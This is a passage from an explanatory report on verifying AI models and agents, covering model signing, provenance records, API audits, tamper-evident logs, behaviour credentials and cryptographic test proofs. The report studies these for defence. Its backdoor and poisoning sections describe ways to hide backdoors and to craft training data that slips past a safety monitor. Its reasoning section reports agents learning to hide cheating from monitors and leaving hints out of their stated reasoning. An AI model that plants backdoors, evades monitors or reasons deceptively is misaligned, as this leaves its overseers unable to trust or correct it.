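*s* = Sign(publisher's key, *F*)

The recipient's software computes the digests again, compares them with *F* and verifies *s*.

A model consists of several files that have to fit together, so it needs one signature over the whole list of files. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, the file that determines how the model splits text into pieces. Every signature would be valid even though nobody had tested that combination.

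OMS accepts many kinds of key, including a bare key with no certificate. With a bare key, recipients can tell that the same source signed two releases, but not who that source is. Publishers who don't want to guard a key for years can use Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account and receives a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a temporary key to that account. A public log records the signature, so recipients can check later that the certificate was valid when the publisher signed.

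To verify a model this way, the recipient has to enter the account they expect to have signed it and that account's login provider, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. This protects the recipient only if they already know which account the developer uses. If they copy the account name from a fraudulent download page, the check will still succeed.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the format.

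If a developer signs a model only at publication, an insider can alter the weights between training and signing, and the signature will cover the altered file. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. It also recommends that recipients verify the files immediately before loading them, because an intruder could change them after the download.

CoSAI sometimes overstates what signing does. It says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only for recipients who check the signature against the right publisher. It also suggests that signing and lineage records make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This seems wrong, because a signature is good evidence that the producer released the file, and a customer suing over a defective model could use that evidence against the producer.

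### Recording how a developer made the model

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a build platform turned source code into a program. Google (2023) argued for applying it to models. SLSA's *Build* defines what each level requires:

- At level 1, a record of the build exists, but anyone can easily forge it.
- At level 2, a hosted platform creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
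- At level 3, the platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach. This protects against most tampering during the build.

An attack on 11 May 2026 showed how much the level matters. Attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a widely used set of programming tools, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026) explains that the TanStack files carried valid build records naming the right source, platform and procedure. The attackers had planted code in a cache that the real build later loaded, and this code stole the build's login token from memory. Several reports described the records as level 3, but the platform did not meet level 3's isolation requirements, which would have prevented the attackers' code from reaching the build through the cache.

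Checking for the expected platform would not have helped, because the attackers used the genuine one. SLSA points out that both builds failed but still published packages, which monitoring could have caught within minutes.

These levels are harder to apply to models. Level 3 moves trust from the individual programmer to the build platform, which works well if a separate company runs that platform. A large AI developer often trains on machines it controls, so it would be vouching for itself. A level 3 record could still protect the developer against a rogue employee but would give outsiders little protection against the developer.

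Independent rebuilding, which SLSA recommends for ordinary software, is less practical for large models. Repeating a model's training could cost millions of euros, and small differences in how chips round numbers would usually produce a different file.

An AI bill of materials lists a model's parts, such as its datasets, base model and software libraries. CoSAI mentions SPDX, an international standard for listing software components, as one format the industry is extending to AI. If the list includes digests, recipients can check the parts they can obtain, but they still can't check that the list is complete. A developer that trained on pirated books can leave them out, and no signature check will reveal the omission.

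Many developers also publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card has no cryptographic link to the model a company actually runs. A developer can link the card to the model file by including the card in the signed list, so that nobody can attach it to a different model. But the signature will still be valid if the card exaggerates a test score.

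### Proofs of training

A developer could train a model on one dataset and sign a record that names another, and every signature would be valid. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

In one approach, called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training. A verifier then repeats some of the steps between two copies and checks that the results match. Because different chips give slightly different results, the verifier has to allow small errors. Researchers later used this tolerance to create false training histories that passed the check.

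Cryptographic proofs give much stronger evidence but take a lot of computation. The developer's computer produces a short proof that it performed every step of a calculation correctly, and the verifier can check this proof quickly without repeating the work. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, and their training can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Running the training in protected hardware takes far less computation than proving it, but the evidence is then no more reliable than the hardware.

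A proof also has to cover the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can do damage by choosing these numbers while otherwise following the agreed procedure. The paper suggests that the verifier could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove it had drawn them fairly, or several servers could generate them together. Even then, such proofs suit a customer that specifies the whole procedure and only rents computing power. The problem is considerably harder if the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise, as most buyers of AI models are.

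### Tracing a recalled model

Signed records are most useful for finding affected models after something goes wrong. Suppose the developer of the base model discovers that one release sometimes adds a zero to quantities. The developer publishes the digest of that release and asks everyone to stop using the release.

A company that runs the original file can find out within minutes by comparing digests. The company that supplies the firm's purchasing agent can't, because it has fine-tuned and compressed the model, and both steps changed the digest. It needs a signed record connecting its model to the one it started from. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and describes it as the second of three maturity stages, after basic file signing. With a complete chain, the software company could identify every affected model and warn the chair-buying firm.

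The chain of records stops at the first company that didn't keep them. CoSAI expects this to be common, since companies at different stages supply one another. Training metadata was also only planned for OMS when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, so a valid OMS signature doesn't by itself mean that a model's ancestry is recorded.

If an intruder at a download site had altered the model to order ten times too much, a signature check would have detected the change before the agent ordered anything. But the genuine model would have passed the check even if it misread 10 as 100.

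### Backdoors in genuine files

Worse, the genuine model could contain a backdoor, a hidden condition that changes its behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds it accurate. The company then secretly charges applicants to change a few digits of the loan amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

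The paper gives two main ways to build such a backdoor. One works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a component that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input and changes the answer if it finds one. As long as nobody can forge the signature, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so the bank could run millions of tests without finding the backdoor. This guarantee holds only if the bank tests the model without examining its weights, which might reveal the added component.

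The other way escapes detection even if the bank examines the weights and training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but hides a secret pattern in the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. To tell the result from an honest model, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple designs, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer, but not for the large language models inside today's agents.

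The bank may not be able to remove a backdoor it hasn't found. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but the bank needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who expects this defence can make them larger. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept some risk of a backdoor. Their result shows that developers can plant such backdoors, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

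Outsiders who can only slip examples into the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only by choosing which inputs to label with the bad behaviour. It proves that a backdoor of this kind can't be both easy to plant and infeasible to reconstruct. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and obtain a detector. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

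This result offers limited reassurance because the defender needs access to the weights and many inputs that trigger the backdoor, and may have no such inputs before the first attack. The result also doesn't cover attackers who control the weights or the random numbers, as the attackers Goldwasser and colleagues describe do.

The company that trains and signs a model has this control, so it is in the best position to hide a backdoor. Its signature protects recipients against outsiders who alter the file later, but not against the company itself.

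### Training data that passes inspection

An honest developer may also release a harmful model without knowing it. Developers screen training data for harmful content and could sign the results, but two studies from late 2026 suggest that these signed results would be weaker evidence than they appear.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had Claude write training examples intended to make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developer's intentions. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against this monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker. An ordinary attacker would probably get fewer tries at the real monitor,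 and Anthropic has other defences. But the study shows that data can pass a monitor and still teach harmful behaviour.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a problem that better screening of individual datasets might not solve. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

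Their explanation is that a model trained on the poisoned lists alone can't tell whether the German goes with the task or with the name. The clean lists show the same task without the name, so the model learns to connect German with Michael.

They saw a similar effect with harmful behaviour. Training only on examples of a model cheating on its tasks, each paired with an instruction that invited the cheating, had little effect. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed low.

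Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and with poisoned data they had constructed themselves. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, so the effect on large commercial models is unknown. The logical point still applies more widely. A developer could hold signed statements that datasets A and B each passed a safety test and still know little about a model trained on both. Tests of the finished model are more informative, but they could also miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers never try.

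A bill of materials that lists the exact mixture of training datasets would still help after a problem appeared. If customers reported strange behaviour connected with one name or phrase, investigators could find which datasets contained it and retrain the model without them.

### Testing a model behind an API

Unlike the recipients discussed so far, a customer of a hosted model has only the model's replies, not its file. The provider could save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

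*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai and colleagues, lists possible substitutes for the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a fine-tuned variant or an unrelated model. The provider may also substitute a model by accident. An auditor wants a test that rarely accuses an honest provider and rarely misses a substitution.

Model Equality Testing, a method from 2024, compares a service's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, collects several replies to each, and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. With an average of about ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compression, about 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published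 weights.

Those 11 services may not have been cheating, because a provider might use different randomness settings, add its own hidden instructions or run different software. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that auditors who compare a service with a single reference set-up will mistake such legitimate choices for substitution.

Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting subtle model substitutions and catching providers that adapt to the test. Log probabilities, which show how probable each word was under the model, are better evidence, but many services do not return them.

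A provider can also make detection harder by replacing the model on only some requests. If it does so on a fraction ρ of them, the replies follow the mixture

(1 − ρ) × advertised model + ρ × substitute

If a service uses a substitute model for a fraction ρ of requests, its average difference from an honest service is proportional to ρ. A test that compares averages therefore needs roughly 1/ρ² times as many replies to detect the substitute as it would if the service used it for every request. When ρ is 5%, that is about 400 times as many.

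*API-TAIL* is designed for this case. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own machines and calculates how likely that model would have been to write each reply from the service. It concentrates on the least likely replies, where an occasional substitute should stand out more than in an average. The auditor needs the model's weights but only the returned text from the service, so the method works for an open model such as Qwen. A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy and can only compare the service's replies with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change but not which model was running at either time.

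Customers often have even less evidence. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) assumes an auditor who works after the event, sees only a fixed user interface, and can't control prompts or settings. Its method uses the reasoning summaries that some services display. These summaries also come from the provider, so the auditor needs to consider whether the provider could imitate the ones expected from the claimed model.

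A dishonest provider can also recognise test prompts and answer them with the advertised model while answering everyone else's with a cheaper one, so auditors should use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, such as real purchase orders.

Even a very good test measures a service over many requests, but the firm and its supplier are arguing about a single request. Suppose an audit shows that the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, chosen at random. Without other evidence, the chance that the cheaper model handled the firm's order for 100 chairs would be about 5%. Even if it did, the advertised model might have made the same mistake.

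## Does a signed action log show what the agent did?

In a dispute about a single order, a log of the agent's actions is usually better evidence than any test of the model. Cryptography can make it very hard to change such a log undetected. But it can't show that the log is complete or that its entries were true when written, and disputes are often about these points.

### A hash chain for the chair order

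Suppose a software company runs the firm's purchasing agent and keeps its log. If the company signs each entry separately, it can still delete an entry, or sign a different one in its place, and every remaining signature will be valid. A hash chain makes this harder because each entry's digest also covers the digest before it:

*d*₁ = *H*(entry 1)

*d*ᵢ = *H*(entry *i*, *d*ᵢ₋₁)

After the dispute begins, an employee of the company changes entry 2 to "100 chairs, at most €20,000" to make the mistake look like the firm's. The table shows the effect with invented four-character digests (real ones usually have 64 characters).

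| Entry | What the agent's software recorded | Digest stored at the time | Digest recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 Task opened for the firm's manager | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | 10:01 Instruction received: 10 chairs, at most €2,000 | c41e | 7b02 |
| 3 | 10:05 Order sent: 100 chairs, €18,000 | 08d7 | e6a5 |
| 4 | 10:06 Supplier's confirmation received | 95bc | 2d4f |

Anyone who recomputes the chain gets 7b02 for entry 2, but the log has c41e. The employee can make the altered log consistent again by also replacing the last three digests. But if the firm wrote down 95bc at 10:07, it can see that the log now ends in 2d4f instead. The chain therefore protects the firm only if someone outside the company has kept an earlier digest.

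Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described another approach in 1998, for computers that an intruder might later take over. The computer derives a new secret key for each log entry from the previous key, then erases the previous key. An intruder who arrives at noon finds only the noon key, so they can't forge the morning's entries. This is less useful against a dishonest company, which could have kept a copy of the first key.

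### Merkle trees

To check that entry 2 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the firm would have to work through all the later ones. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reduced this work with a form of Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs. If *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the digests of the four entries on their own, then

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

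root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company sends the firm that entry along with *h*₁ and *h*₃₄. The firm computes *h*₂, combines it with *h*₁ and then with *h*₃₄, and compares the result with the root it already has. It doesn't need to see the other entries, which may concern other customers.

Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* entries contains about log₂ *n* digests. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 20 digests. At 32 bytes each, the proof is 640 bytes.

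A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Crosby and Wallach require both kinds of proof because they assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest and that auditors will challenge it. In 2009, their software could add more than 1,750 entries a second. At that rate, if the firm's 40 agents each place ten orders a day and every order produces 50 entries, adding a day's entries would take about 12 seconds. Keeping the log takes little computing, but somebody has to request the proofs and check them.

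### Showing everyone the same history

A dishonest company could also keep two trees, one showing the supplier an instruction for 10 chairs and the other showing the firm an instruction for 100. Each tree would grow normally, so neither party would notice anything wrong. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* describes this kind of fork as unavoidable when users rely on a log server.

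The company can make forks detectable by publishing signed summaries, each containing the root, the number of entries and the time. The firm and the supplier can detect a fork this way only if they compare summaries. If they find different roots for the same number of entries, the company's signatures on both summaries are strong evidence of cheating.

Certificate Transparency uses this technique for website certificates. Google engineers developed it after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, in 2011 and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Issuers now submit certificates to public logs, and major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. An issuer can still sign a false certificate, but the owner of the domain can find it in the logs.

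SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) extends the idea to other signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) sets it out as an internet standard. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its own registration rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt. A recipient can verify the receipt without contacting the service. In a sample receipt for a log of eight entries, the proof has three digests, which matches the formula.

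The standard covers software supply chains, but the same method could work for purchase orders. It would help with the agent's one-hour signing key, because a thief who obtained it a week later could not get a receipt dated 10:06. However, the receipt gives the time of registration, not the time of the event. If someone wrote an instruction at 11:00 and labelled it 10:01, its receipt would be dated 11:00 or later.

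### Four properties of a log

"Tamper-evident" covers only the first two properties in this table, though buyers may assume that it covers all four.

| Property | In the chair log | What cryptography provides |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed an entry | Entry 2 has its original quantity | Strong evidence, if an outsider kept an earlier summary |
| Nobody has removed an entry | Entry 2 is still there | Strong evidence, for entries that an outsider's summary covers |
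| The software left nothing out | If the agent read a web page at 10:03, the log includes it | None |
| Every entry is true | The agent really sent an order for 100 chairs | Only evidence of who signed the entry |

Even the first two depend on how often the company publishes a summary. If it publishes one at 10:00 and the next at 11:00, it can rewrite the whole chair order at 10:30 without contradicting anything it has published.

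For the other two properties, Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by accident, and can register some statements while withholding others. They advise relying parties to reject statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust. If the chair supplier refused unregistered orders, the agent could not place an order there without logging it. This doesn't work for the web page, because no outsider requires a receipt showing that the agent read it.

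Software can also log false entries by accident. If it writes "order sent" just before the network connection fails, the log will contain a correctly signed record of an order that was never sent.

### Why attestation doesn't complete the log

Even if remote attestation uses hardware to show that approved software was running, a log written by that software isn't necessarily trustworthy. *On the Relationship Between Remote Attestation and Behavioral Evidence Recording* (Kamimura, 2026) explains why. Kamimura works for an organisation that promotes its own audit-trail protocol, which makes the warning more persuasive.

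An attestation describes a system at one moment, while a log covers a period. The log is more credible if the system stayed in the attested state throughout that period, but neither the attestation nor the log establishes that it did. Even if it did, the approved software could have a logging bug or omit some events by design.

There may also be no cryptographic link between the attestation and the log. Suppose the software company has one clean server and one altered server. It attests the clean server, runs the agent on the altered one, and shows the supplier the clean server's attestation with the altered server's log. Each record passes its own checks. Kamimura describes several such attacks, including one that pairs an old attestation with a log from another context.

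A designer can close some of these gaps by having the measured software create the log's signing key inside a trusted execution environment and put a digest of the public key in the hardware report. The supplier could then tell that the entries came from the attested program, if the hardware is sound and the key stays secret. Kamimura's draft does not define such a link between the key and the report, and the link would still not reveal an event that the program never recorded.

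### Getting records from someone else

To detect missing and false entries, the firm needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful but cannot give a third party proof that is hard to deny. They propose that services record each request as it arrives, instead of relying on the agent's description of it.

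A gateway that the agent's calls pass through can log them from outside the agent. If the agent orders 100 chairs but reports 10, the gateway's log will show the difference, provided that it records the content of orders. The firm has to block every route around the gateway, protect a system that handles prices and personal data, and decide whether agents may keep working when that system fails. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and during those hours the agents must either stop or act without being logged. If the software company runs the gateway, the firm still relies on that company's honesty.

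**Receipts from the other party.** The supplier can sign a receipt for the exact order it received:

*R* = Sign(supplier's key; *H*(order), time)

If the firm keeps this receipt and the supplier keeps the signed order, each will have evidence if the other later substitutes a different quantity. If the agent's log omits an order, the receipt for that order will also reveal the omission. But the supplier has to run the software, protect another key and accept that its signature may be used against it in court. One side also has to sign first, and the other can then refuse to sign. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened.

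**Outside witnesses.** An independent witness signs a new summary only after checking that it extends the last one. If the log needs signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, any two conflicting summaries must share at least

2*k* − *n* witnesses

An honest witness will not sign two conflicting summaries of the log. If each summary needs signatures from four of the five witnesses, the company would have to corrupt at least three of them to show two histories. The witnesses need little computing power, but someone has to find independent organisations and perhaps pay them for years. Requiring four signatures also makes the log less reliable, because it cannot publish a summary if two witnesses are offline. Witnesses who see only digests cannot tell whether an entry is false or missing.

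**Reconciliation** compares the log with records that exist for other reasons. If the log shows an order for 10 chairs, but the bank statement shows a payment of €18,000 and the warehouse counted 100 chairs, something is wrong with the log. This check works even if the agent bypassed the gateway, and it is probably the best choice for purchases. It takes staff time, because partial deliveries and late invoices also cause mismatches. With 400 orders a day, a 2% rate of innocent mismatches, and 15 minutes spent on each mismatch, the firm would need two hours of work a day. Reconciliation also happens late, perhaps after the chairs have arrived, and it misses actions that affect neither money nor stock, such as reading a confidential file.

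For the chair order, I would combine a supplier's receipt with reconciliation before adding witnesses, because a disagreement between the two companies about an order is more likely than a forged history.

### Actions and reasons

Even a complete and accurate log might show only that the agent received an instruction for 10 chairs, read a web page and ordered 100, not why the number changed.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a log of this text may not reliably explain the action. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so even a detailed explanation may omit what changed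 the answer.

The evaluation organisation METR got a more encouraging result later that year. It used hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and their reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hint. This suggests that written reasoning is better evidence when a decision takes several steps. If the agent compared discounts at different quantities, its reasoning would probably include the comparison, but if a sentence on the page made 100 seem like the right number, the agent might never mention the page.

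Training can make an agent's written reasoning less reliable. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor that read an agent's reasoning during programming tasks caught 95% of its attempts to cheat, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the agent for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer that expects customers to quote its models' reasoning in lawsuits may be tempted to train them to write more presentable reasoning, which could make the text less useful as evidence.

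The models in these three studies are more than a year old, so the percentages may be quite different for current models. Many commercial services also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may not follow the original closely.

The firm can often learn more by running the model again. If the agent orders 100 chairs in 45 of 50 runs with the web page and in none of 50 runs without it, the page very probably contributed to the mistake. Running this test requires the full prompt and page, and access to the same model version and settings. If a log holds only digests, like the tool transcript in a TRACE record, investigators can use it to confirm that they have the right page, but they can't recover the page's text from it.

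### The AUDIT proposal

Kühlewind and Birkholz want to make it possible to combine records from different companies. In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The traveller, a booking agency and an airline each used an agent, and the traveller needs to know which agent made the mistake before asking for a refund.

The proposal, called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), starts with four kinds of record. Applied to the chairs, they would be:

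- an interaction record of the manager's instruction to buy 10 chairs;
- a delegation record of the authority that one agent passed to another;
- an authorisation transition record of any change in permission, such as an approval to spend more;
- an action record of the order for 100 chairs.

All four would carry the same trace identifier, and each could point to the event that led to it. An auditor could follow the order for 100 chairs back to the instruction for 10 and see where the quantity changed. This would be much better than separate logs whose entries nobody can match.

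The links are only as reliable as the records, though. The design assumes that the agent is untrustworthy and checks its account partly against services' own records. It also recommends using several transparency services where there is concern that one could be compromised. Kühlewind and Birkholz exclude the case in which all the operators collude, and they do not claim to solve model alignment. They also allow each agent's operator to run its own record store, which is cheaper, but they acknowledge that this requires more trust in that operator.

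Kühlewind took the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, circulating a draft charter on 20 May 2026 in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. Two days later, Kühlewind formally requested a session that could lead to a working group. According to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, the organisation declined the request on 6 July, and the entry gives no reason. Overlap may have been a concern, since the request listed six existing groups working on related technology.

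The IETF scheduled 90 minutes for a session at its November meeting in San Francisco, including half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter. Presenters were due to cover uses by consumers and by companies setting up cloud services, as well as the auditing of audio and text. Flanagan, who reported on the meeting, was concerned that shared identifiers could let different services piece together a person's activities. For instance, an airline might learn that a traveller has a medical condition and is flying to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

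Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest three measures that make it harder for an unauthorised observer to match records: keeping the text of conversations out of the transparency log and registering only its digest, using different identifiers for different services, and encrypting some information so that only an auditor can read it. Each measure also adds work for a legitimate investigator. Even a digest reveals that an interaction took place and roughly when. If the chair-buying firm registers every order publicly under its own name, a supplier could count the entries and learn how busy the firm's purchasing department is before negotiating the next price.

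## Can a certificate show that an agent will behave safely?

A log records what an agent has done, but before the firm lets an agent spend its money, it wants evidence that the agent won't order 100 chairs instead of 10. Several proposals therefore add a claim about behaviour to an agent's credentials. Such a certificate can be good evidence that a model or agent passed a particular test, or that one action meets a written rule. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave next month, because the agent may have changed by then and will face situations the test didn't cover.

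### A signed test score

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a decentralised identifier and has issuers sign statements about its origin, abilities and compliance with regulations. The issuer runs a standard test before signing a statement about ability. The paper's sample credential lists a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents. This is the average of the agent's scores for planning (0.82), web shopping (0.75), operating a computer (0.68) and lateral thinking (0.89).

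If the firm's purchasing agent carried this credential, the chair supplier could verify that the issuer had signed these scores for this agent's identifier. The web shopping score is the most relevant, but it doesn't show whether the agent lost points for choosing the wrong colour or for ordering ten times too many items.

At best, a credential like this supports the claim that, according to its issuer, a particular version of the agent got a particular score on a particular test on a particular date. The sample supports less, because it gives the version of the test but not the test date, and it identifies the agent only by an identifier, without a digest of the model, prompt or tools. Its digest of the test data begins with the same seven characters as the digest of an empty file. This is surely a placeholder, but if an issuer signed a credential containing it, the signature would still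 be valid.

The issuer does check the agent's underlying model by sending a new prompt and looking in the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the developer's software hides in the model's text. But an agent could get that one reply from the claimed model and use a cheaper model for its ordinary work. Xu and colleagues call their scheme "trustless" in the paper's title, but they assume in their security argument that issuers do their job correctly.

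### What can change after the test

Suppose the firm's agent passed its test in June and ordered the 100 chairs in November. Any of these changes could have happened in between and caused the mistake.

| What changed | Example | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The firm adds "take volume discounts where possible" | A digest of the prompt in the credential, if someone measures the prompt in use |
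| Tools | The supplier's ordering tool starts counting in boxes of ten | A digest of the tool's description, if the supplier updated the description |
| Memory | The agent stores a note about an earlier order for 100 chairs | A digest of the memory, but this changes after almost every task |
| Model | The developer replaces the model behind the same name | An attestation from the company that runs the model |

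An issuer could include digests of the model, prompt and tools in the credential and have it expire after a few weeks. The firm would then need a new test after every prompt edit, which would give it a reason to put off useful edits.

Xu and colleagues recognise that a fixed credential misses such changes, so they add two checks when agents meet. One agent asks the other to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a digest, which shows that the other agent is online and its tools work. The two agents also compare digests of their conversation so far, in case one of them has lost part of it. In experiments, the whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds. An agent about to order 100 chairs instead of the 10 the firm told it to buy could pass both checks, because the firm's instruction isn't part of the agent's conversation with the supplier.

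### Tests that outsiders can verify

A supplier that relies on a signed score has to believe that the issuer really ran the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, reduce this dependence by running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They assume that the developer won't hand over its weights and that the auditor won't reveal its questions, since a developer who saw them could train the model to answer them. Their protocol has three steps:

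1. The developer may first compress the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the digest of the original to the digest of the compressed version.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Both first verify which software the TEE is running. The TEE runs the test and publishes the result in a transparency log.
3. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads it only if its digest matches the tested one. It signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's digest and the test result.

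In simplified form, the published result is

*A* = Sign(hardware key; digest of the TEE's software, *H*(model), *H*(test), score)

The third step is the most useful for a customer of a hosted model. It would let the firm show that the auditor had tested the same model that specified 100 chairs.

The first step proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. A difference in set-up may explain part of the gap.

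The prototype was also expensive. It ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues report a figure of 21.7 times, which seems to cover only the move to ordinary processors and leave out the extra cost of the TEE. They expect protected AI chips to cut the overhead to as little as 5 times.

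*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a first live deployment of this idea, which tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A second private test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, was designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The developer did not see the questions, and the testers did not see the model's weights.

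Customers still rarely get the third step. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in September that none of the four large vendors it examined offered NVIDIA's protected mode through their APIs. But such a service is feasible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft whose attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. That policy would reveal two of the four changes in the table.

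All of these designs depend on the hardware, which researchers have repeatedly broken. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each recipient can choose which one to trust. But an attacker who breaks any one of these TEEs can steal the weights and the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip maker. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains that such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a given digest gave certain test answers, while keeping the weights secret.

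Generating these proofs used to be far too slow for language models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) needed 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to generate one proof about a tiny model with 250,000 parameters, and a language model needs a proof for every token it writes. Checking each proof took less than three seconds, so the developer did nearly all the work.

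Newer systems are much faster. zkLLM, another system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (November 2026) needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Proving a test with 500 answers of that length would take roughly two to three and a half hours. *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, but it reports that FlashProve, another recent system, does so at a similar speed. Such proofs are therefore fast enough for an occasional test, although proving every reply to every customer would probably still be too expensive.

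South and colleagues suggest an arrangement for everyday use that takes less computation, in which the provider answers immediately and proves a reply only if a customer challenges it. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies and can't predict which replies customers will challenge. Sixty random challenges would then have about a 95% chance of including at least one reply from the cheaper model, which the provider couldn't prove. The firm could also challenge the reply that specified 100 chairs.

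Proving how a whole agent performed is harder than proving what a model wrote. For a web shopping test, the developer would also have to prove that the simulated shop responded correctly at each step and that the agent's software passed those responses to the model unchanged.

### Proving that one order meets a rule

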